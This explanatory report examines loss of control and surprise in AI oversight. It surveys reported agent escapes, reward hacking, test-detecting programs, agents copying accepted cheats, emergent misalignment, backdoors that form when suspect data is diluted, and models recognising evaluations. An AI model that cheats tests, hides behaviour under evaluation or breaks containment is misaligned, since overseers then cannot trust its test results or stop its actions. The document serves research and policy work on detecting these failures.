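# Anticipating surprise and loss of control in the oversight of advanced AI

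## What counts as a surprise, and what counts as losing control?

Oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and being able to correct or stop it in time. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Operators of older software could work out what a program might do by reading the rules a programmer had written. Current AI models learn their behaviour from data, so there is no such list of rules to read, and more and more of them act as well as answer, for example by running code, filling in forms and sending messages. Their operators have had some unpleasant surprises. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in July 2026, agents under test at the AI company OpenAI got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and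 data. Whether that was a loss of control depends on the facts of the case and on who is defining the phrase.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. To book a trip, for example, an agent searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the airline's form and pays. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, warned in its preliminary report that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating.

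An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model an old program with a known security hole and count how often it finds and exploits the hole. A model may be able to exploit the hole but seldom do so unless asked, so evaluators distinguish ability from propensity, the model's readiness to do it. The testers would run both the model and the program in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the system under test away from everything else. Here, the sandbox would be a machine with no internet connection.

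Reward hacking means reaching a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent told to speed up a slow program might instead alter the clock that times it. This makes evaluations unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, warns that a model could score well through a loophole while its dangerous abilities go unnoticed until people are already using it. Models also now regularly recognize test prompts as tests, which is called evaluation awareness and gives testers a second reason to doubt a good result.

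Many failures are ordinary mistakes, in which a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or misreads the question. Better systems will make these mistakes less often. In misalignment, by contrast, the system's actions work over many steps toward a goal that conflicts with what the user wanted. The UN panel says, in a passage included in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, that better planning and problem-solving do not cure misalignment and can strengthen the unwanted behaviour. Here, words such as "goal" and "deception" describe a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system feels or wants anything.

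### Oversight without control, and control without oversight

A system is under control when it stays within the limits its operator set, while oversight concerns the people around it. The two usually occur together, but one can exist without the other.

Suppose a bank runs an agent that sorts incoming mail overnight and has no permission to send or delete anything. Nobody reads its logs. For a year it stays within its limits, so the bank has control but no oversight. Then a software update gives the agent permission to send mail, and a customer receives a bad message before anyone at the bank knows about it.

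The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, encountered the reverse case in the summer of 2026. According to institute figures cited in the Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs during a cyber evaluation. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access. After detecting unusual data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Oversight worked well enough, though only after the agents had exceeded their limits.

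A hypothetical case in the same op-ed is more troubling. A military operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the job, keeps issuing changes through another service. The operator appears to have both oversight and control but has neither. Assumed controllability is the untested belief that one could stop or correct a system if necessary. As a safeguard against it, the op-ed proposes a standard under which accountable people must be able, within the time the mission requires, to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope. The standard does not require proof that the system intended to defy anyone.

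Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly locked down their agents after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. Verma also argues that nobody can contain what they cannot see. Taken literally, that last claim is too strong, because a machine with no network connection stays contained whether or not anyone monitors it. But operators can't know that a machine has no network connection without checking, and many have been wrong about this.

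### Four definitions of losing control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Definitions differ over how severe and how lasting the situation must be, and four matter most here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the narrowest wording. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote theirs for emergency planners in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared earlier definitions and then built their own scale in the *Loss of Control Playbook*. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The UN panel's definition comes from its first thematic brief, of September 2026, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

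A small incident in 2025 helps distinguish surprise from loss of control. An AI coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, but restoring control was easy.

| Definition | What has to happen | How hard recovery must be | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control | Extremely costly or impossible | No |
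| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | No condition | Only if the consequences were potentially catastrophic |
| Stix and colleagues | Harm passes a national-level threshold of about $1.4 billion | Difficult, or impossible | No, it is a "Deviation" |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | No condition | On a literal reading, yes |

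The UN panel's definition of losing control depends heavily on the word "reliably". An agent that follows its instructions nine times in ten does not follow them reliably, so much of the market might meet the definition, given how the panel describes agents. The panel did not draw that conclusion. It presented the July incident as a warning of one possible route to losing control, and its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, contains no estimate of how likely or how near a severe loss of control is.

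The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar wording, but Stix and colleagues argue against reading it literally. The code lists loss of control as a "systemic" risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a wiped database has no such impact. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 has an even looser definition, which covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That would include a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for one.

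Experts can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether control was lost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, the Hindustan Times reported. By the Safety Report's definition, none had occurred, because operators had regained control of their systems. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and called on governments to agree on a shared definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that loss-of-control scenarios have only weak plausibility, but still recommends clearer concepts and continued monitoring, arguing that vagueness encourages overreaction as well as inaction.

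All four definitions best fit a system that escapes someone's control, but people can also lose control gradually without any system escaping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people's work and participation. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, even though each employer or ministry that hands over one more decision is acting sensibly from its own point of view. The Safety Report calls this passive loss of control and leaves it out of its main discussion, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both passive and active loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, holds that control is most likely to be lost gradually. That makes it hard to design an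 alarm, because a gradual loss has no obvious moment at which the alarm should go off.

### Severity, persistence and Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues built their scale by searching 130 works on the implications of advanced AI for scenarios. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only twelve were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic cost of the outcome.

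They placed those twelve on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes keeping the system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. They compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, and treat repairing the damage, like setting the fallen dominoes upright, as a separate task.

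Economic damage stands in for both axes, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

One dollar of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The minimum for an event to count as loss of control comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The cheapest of the twelve scenarios cost about $30 billion, which scores about 71.

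Below the boundary lies Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain. Imagine a wholesaler that tells its purchasing agent to collect quotes for printer paper. The agent orders eleven lorryloads. A clerk notices the confirmations, blocks the company card and spends a cross week arranging returns. (OpenAI's agent Operator did something like this in 2025, on a smaller scale, when it bought an item after its user had asked only for the cheapest option.)

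Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. For example, an agent that reconciles payments between banks might begin reversing valid transfers. Its operator shuts it down, but copies at partner banks keep running, treat the corrections as errors, and reverse those too. The central bank suspends clearing for nine days while engineers rebuild the records. Firms miss payrolls, some fail, and the cost reaches tens of billions of dollars. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in this band.

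Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, and in the scenarios it means extinction. Suppose several nuclear powers have given AI systems authority to launch, and the systems mistake one another's precautions for attacks and fire. Engineers switch off every system that afternoon, but soot is already blocking the sunlight, harvests fail for years and everyone dies in the famine. The example shows why persistence covers both the systems, which were easy to stop, and the harm, which was impossible to stop.

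The scale is useful for sorting scenarios but less reliable as a measurement. Because Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and for persistence, every scenario falls on one diagonal line, and the graph cannot show an event that is costly but brief. Suppose an AI system disrupts a stock exchange for ten minutes, destroys $100 billion and then stops when told. The damage would make this a Bounded loss of control, but the ease of containment would make it a Deviation. The lower boundary is also shaky. Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of low-damage scenarios that researchers do not mean small events when they speak of losing control, but people who write scenarios tend to pick dramatic ones, and large disasters are the ones that already have damage estimates. They concede that extinction may be over-represented because its damage is easy to estimate, that none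 of their boundaries is exact, and that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition and points out that people might survive an irrecoverable loss of control but remain permanently at the margins of a world they no longer run. He also separates adversarial loss, in which a system works against its operators, from accidental loss, in which systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, because emergency plans for one may be useless for the other.

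### Unforeseen surprises and disregarded warnings

A surprise is an event that the operator did not expect. If nobody responsible had thought of the event, it is an unforeseen surprise. If someone had predicted it or seen signs of it and nobody acted, it is a disregarded warning, though it can feel the same to the operator when it happens.

Unforeseen dangers and ignored warnings call for different remedies. To prepare for the unforeseen, an organisation can try to help its staff imagine more possibilities by bringing in outsiders or rehearsing unusual cases. It can also make preparations that work whatever the cause, such as testing a way to cut a system's network access or keeping staff who can still do the job by hand. None of this helps much when someone had already predicted the problem. In that case it is more useful to ask who received the warning, what they stood to lose by acting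 on it, and whether they had the authority to halt the work. Similarly, a hotline for worried employees does not help with dangers that no employee has thought of.

In some respects, the July incident followed warnings that had been disregarded. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, said in September that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's "immediate lesson" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had published its warning indicators five months earlier, mapped the incident onto them in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

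That title calls for some caution, because after almost any disaster someone can find a document that predicted it, among dozens of others that predicted things that never happened. Bengio's three conditions gave no date or route. A fair test is whether the warning was specific enough to suggest a particular action, and whether it reached someone who could have taken that action. Advice to check that a sandbox has no path to the internet passes easily. A general forecast that agents will one day escape does not, and an operator who has heard only that forecast may be genuinely surprised by the particular event. Warnings can also arrive while an event is under way, as an odd entry in a log. Russell's question about July concerned this kind of warning: at what point should someone have known that the agents had left?

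### Three claims about surprise and control

The case for preparing in advance rests on three claims. People tend to accept or reject all three together, though each could be true without the others.

One claim is that AI systems can surprise even careful operators. This claim would be false, or at least unimportant, if testing before release could uncover everything that matters.

Another claim, this one about people and organisations, is that operators overrate their control. Much of the evidence for it is older than modern AI and comes from cockpits and control rooms. Operators might overrate their control of a perfectly predictable machine if they had never tried the off switch, and operators of a very erratic system might be modest enough not to.

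The remaining claim is that an institution can routinely get its members to picture a disaster concretely enough to prepare for it, without relying on one person who is good at foreseeing disasters and happens to be believed. Of the three claims, this is the easiest to accept on weak evidence, because people generally leave a crisis exercise feeling that they have learned something, and that feeling is a poor guide to whether they will make better decisions in a real crisis.

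## Why do AI systems do things their builders did not foresee?

Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned about learning machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May. He thought most people were wrong to assume that nothing could come out of a machine unless someone had put it in, and that people could therefore interrupt a machine or change its course at any time.

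His best evidence was an IBM checkers program. It scored each possible move by a weighted list of factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. It periodically stopped playing to review past games and adjust the weights to fit the winning ones. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

Wiener also worried about speed. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. An off switch is little use to someone who learns too late to press it. He compared that person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. A fast machine would also pursue the purpose its makers had written down, which might be only "a colorful imitation" of the one they had in mind. For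 example, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. His main argument, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, he argued, either specified in advance or derived by rules that the programmer specified. Newspapers noticed the dispute, and in one clipping from that year, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, IBM's experts assured readers that electronic brains were no threat to man's world.

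Samuel was right that there is no magic in what AI systems do. Everything a current model does follows from its code, its training data, its input and a little deliberate randomness, and none of the explanations below requires it to have a will. But that doesn't mean the programmer knows what it will do. Someone who writes down the rules of chess has, in Samuel's sense, put in every game that anyone will ever play, but has foreseen almost none of them. Samuel's claim about intentions did not quite fit even his own checkers program, which adjusted its own weights. It fits current language models worse, because no programmer specifies the rules they follow.

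Wiener's points about speed and purpose still hold up well. His argument that complete intelligence and complete obedience cannot go together is weaker, and rests mainly on an analogy with clever Greek slaves who managed their Roman masters. A system can surprise its builders while obeying them exactly. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". That was fair for the computers of 1981, since most of them ran rules that people had written.

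### Goals that people state imperfectly

In a more everyday example than the war game, Wiener described the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum production. The factory fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he is bankrupt. The factory did what Samuel said machines do. The owner wanted profit, but he programmed the factory to maximize output, which usually goes with profit.

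AI systems often surprise their builders because training needs a number to raise, and the things people want seldom come as numbers. Training makes any behaviour that raises the number more frequent, including behaviour the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of such cases, known as specification gaming. In one of the best-known cases, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so a high score would normally mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and ramming other boats, without ever finishing. It scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

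An odder case comes from digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and the better copiers spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' anecdotes, including one from Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population still sped up, because some mutants did not copy when they received the test environment's inputs. They survived the test and then copied quickly among the others. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the ordinary ones. Programs then evolved that copied fast only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. None of these programs understood what a test was, so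 a rudimentary form of evaluation awareness can arise without any intent to deceive.

Stating the goal more carefully helps less than one would hope. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code for the test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the bad test, but 7% of those working alone cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it received the test's input.

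Then Vaid added one sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in a group that had a teammates' record with nothing in it yet. The sentence was true, and the rule against cheating was still in the instructions. A manager could easily have added the sentence as helpful background.

### Abilities that nobody predicted

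In his 1981 comments, Samuel also described how Wiener had underestimated computers. In 1952 Wiener thought that storing and processing information was beyond them, but this became their main use. Samuel thought Wiener had assumed that what was difficult was impossible.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers can predict this curve in advance, but particular abilities did not improve as smoothly. When OpenAI's GPT-3 models were tested on adding three-digit numbers, those with fewer than six billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who knew the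 curve could have closely forecast the largest model's average error without having a good reason to expect that it could add.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, the chance of getting an n-digit answer entirely right is

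P(whole answer right) = pⁿ

Suppose a task requires a four-digit answer, and a series of increasingly large models gets each digit right 30%, 53% and 95% of the time, an unremarkable improvement. The models then get the whole answer right about 1%, 8% and 81% of the time, close to the GPT-3 figures. The jump disappears if the measure gives credit for each digit.

The objection is right about how such jumps can arise, and it gives forecasters a good reason to look for a finer measure. It is less reassuring for an operator. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and an agent that has completed nine of the ten steps of a break-in is still outside. When it completes the tenth, the operator has a new problem, even if the score per step was rising smoothly. A forecaster also has to know which ability to measure before it appears. For a model's conduct, there may be no finer measure. Rao, Gong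 and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Emergent Mirage* that researchers have no smooth, calibrated scale for how well a model's behaviour matches human values.

In the newest evidence, a model's capability has been a poor guide to how it behaves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, ran five of Anthropic's models, from Claude Opus 4.1 up to Mythos Preview, on the same tasks, once as a single agent and once as a team of nine. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Programs built by teams caught fewer of the cases than programs built by single agents. The shortfall was about 5 percentage points for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6, then 35 and 36 for the more capable Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of all. On the next task, building a program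 that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall of the five, 3 points against 12 to 17 for the others, although the sepsis results would have led people to expect the largest.

### Training on one thing that changes another

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They expect it to change how the model does that task and little else. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, and about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money quickly, or advocated eradicating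 humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team discovered this by accident.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the control models in that experiment did not turn bad, whether they were fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. So the security holes alone were not enough, and it seems to have mattered that the examples gave no innocent reason for them.

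How far the effect spreads varies enormously from model to model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets, 104 combinations in all. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items, leaving out any item on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they worked out how much of the remaining room for deterioration the training had used up:

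Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 20% of its answers before the training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers had almost no such effect. Model size didn't predict the score here either, since Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters scored about the same. Ministral's high score may partly reflect general damage to the model, because it also lost almost seven points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8 may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method left large parts of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much a second run would differ.

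They also found that the usual test can miss the change. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but their average score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A developer who relied on those questions would have seen no sign of the problem before releasing the model.

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training examples are harmless. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on advice that was proper in its own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, or keeping research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about settings where similar advice would be wrong. After the farm examples, the rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men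 and women rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. After the research examples, the rate for questions about people's private data rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. A third pair of subjects, about physical risk, produced smaller increases in two of the models, which had already done badly before the training.

A person checking that training data for bad examples would have found none to remove. Scores on general alignment tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem either. In the privacy case, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, though adding examples from the affected subject did. Bakman and colleagues had an AI model write most of the data for their experiments, and the training and test questions were similarly constructed, so their rates show that this can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does. They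 also found the effect in one existing public dataset.

Clean data can also help an attacker plant a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger in the input and a behaviour the attacker chooses. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model that trained only on poisoned examples and never showed the planted behaviour, which was to answer in German. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the backdoor appeared, and up to a point it grew stronger as they added more. Their explanation is that when every example contains both the trigger and the trait, training ties the trait to the task as a whole. Clean examples provide a contrast, so training ties the trait to the trigger instead. An operator who dilutes suspect data as a precaution could therefore cause the backdoor to form.

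All these effects are sensitive to experimental details, and they can surprise even the researchers who study them. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned as expected. Training it on just forty examples of sound advice then seemed to fix the problem, and the model stayed well behaved even after another round of bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

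### Agents that influence one another

Operators increasingly run agents in groups. In Vaid's team experiments, agents could open a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't, but one test was faulty, so the check accepted the cheats. Among agents with an accepted cheat in view, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those with only honest work in view. In a later experiment with planted files, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

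The file might have encouraged cheating by suggesting that it was allowed or by showing agents how to do it. Vaid tested this by keeping the code the same and changing what the file said about it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But most agents still copied the code, so the working example probably mattered too, since every honest solution in the file had failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, nearly all labeled "rejected", 59 still cheated.

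Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came before the file listed the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the file had no label, and 82% cheated if it already listed the cheat as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the new file was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

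To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and showed every agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating reached 30% after three more rounds in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and the experiments do not show why cheating failed to spread.

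Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception throughout, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but it may not hold elsewhere. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments are also better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts in ordinary use, because most began with a planted cheat and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

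Agents can also fail together without copying anyone, as in the sepsis task from Srinivasan and colleagues. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents must build a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. The program has to treat at least 27 people, and even if it sends everyone else home, the average is $1,445. The agents have to choose which goal to compromise, and a single agent favored the patients more than a team did.

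In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than a single agent. Some agents noticed the harm but explained it away or left it to someone else because it lay outside their part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the average safety gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 percentage points to 4.

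Each agent was, in a way, behaving well, since developers don't want an agent to rewrite parts of a project nobody asked it to touch. This restraint also made the obvious repairs unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best arrangement combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, one coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file in it.

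The explanation is less well supported outside the hospital task. In the news recommender task, testing and repair consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. In ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote worse proposals by the standards of Anthropic's code of conduct for its models, but the gaps were smaller for most of the other models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

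### What builders can predict

Averages and broad trends are easiest to forecast. In 1960 Wiener reported that friends who worked on chess machines expected one to play at master level within 10 to 25 years, and a computer called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. The error curves that Ganguli and colleagues described are even more dependable, and developers use them to plan expensive training runs.

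Emergent misalignment can be partly predicted before any training takes place, though it had looked like the least predictable effect. Li and colleagues recorded the internal activity of unmodified models as they processed the training examples and 822 test prompts, and measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the examples. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to draw the most harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero. Bakman and colleagues found something similar in their farm and privacy cases, where the model's internal activity was already similar for the training questions and the questions that later drew bad answers. Format also matters. When Li's team rewrote bad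 advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average.

How well a model already knows a task may also help predict how far misalignment will spread from it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments on an artificial dataset in which misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from those it had learned poorly.

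Li and colleagues averaged their harm scores over groups of up to twenty prompts, and their main correlation, −0.73, comes from whichever layer of each model gave the strongest result. Any single answer is therefore harder to forecast than that figure suggests. Their method also requires access to the inside of the original model, the training examples, and a fair idea of what people will ask. A company that rents a model from another company usually has a fair idea of what people will ask, but not the access or the training examples.

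## Can tests or proofs rule out surprises in advance?

Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 test tasks before release, and the agent does nothing harmful in any of them. If the agent fails in a fraction p of its tasks, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that n tests in a row come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask how large p could be before such a clean run would be a 1-in-20 fluke. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out:

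p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. For 10,000 clean tests, p is about 0.03%, so the agent could still fail up to about 300 times in a million runs. It could also never fail, and the company can't tell which from these tests.

To bring the bound down to one failure in a million runs, the company would need about three million clean tests. Few testers can afford that. The pace of development and the cost of computing were already straining the people who evaluate the strongest models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which can make the bound too optimistic. Ten thousand tests made by rewording a hundred scenarios may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests, and a hundred clean tests only bring the bound down to 3%.

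The result also applies to only one version of the model. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, so a developer who adjusts the model after testing it should, strictly, start testing again from zero. Developers currently freeze a model before they evaluate it, and it learns nothing lasting from its users afterwards. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that if models start to learn in use, the old test results will describe an earlier version of the model.

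For recent models, though, the first assumption to fail is that the tests resemble real use. Drug makers have a mild version of this problem when the patients in a trial are younger or healthier than the people who later take the drug. But a model, unlike a drug, may also act differently because it is being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

In 96% of runs of one UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

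Raising a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, and a model that reaches that conclusion may still behave as it otherwise would. But the effect on the statistics could be large. In the worst case, the model behaved well in those runs only because of the suspicion. Only 400 of 10,000 clean tests would then be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound would rise from 300 failures in a million runs to about 7,500. Nobody has shown that the worst case holds, but the clean tests can't rule it out.

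Developers publish some evidence on this in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine transcripts from automated audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that an internal sign of evaluation awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

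cheema's complaint is that the card contains almost nothing about which way these choices went, or by how much. It is a fair complaint. The model might have remarked that a scenario looked artificial, which hardly matters, or it might have left a password alone that it would otherwise have used. Researchers have a way to find out, which is to damp the internal activity associated with the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model behaved somewhat worse.

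Without such a measurement, even a large improvement is hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The fall could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI had disagreed over the same two explanations in October, when other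 models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better than it did.

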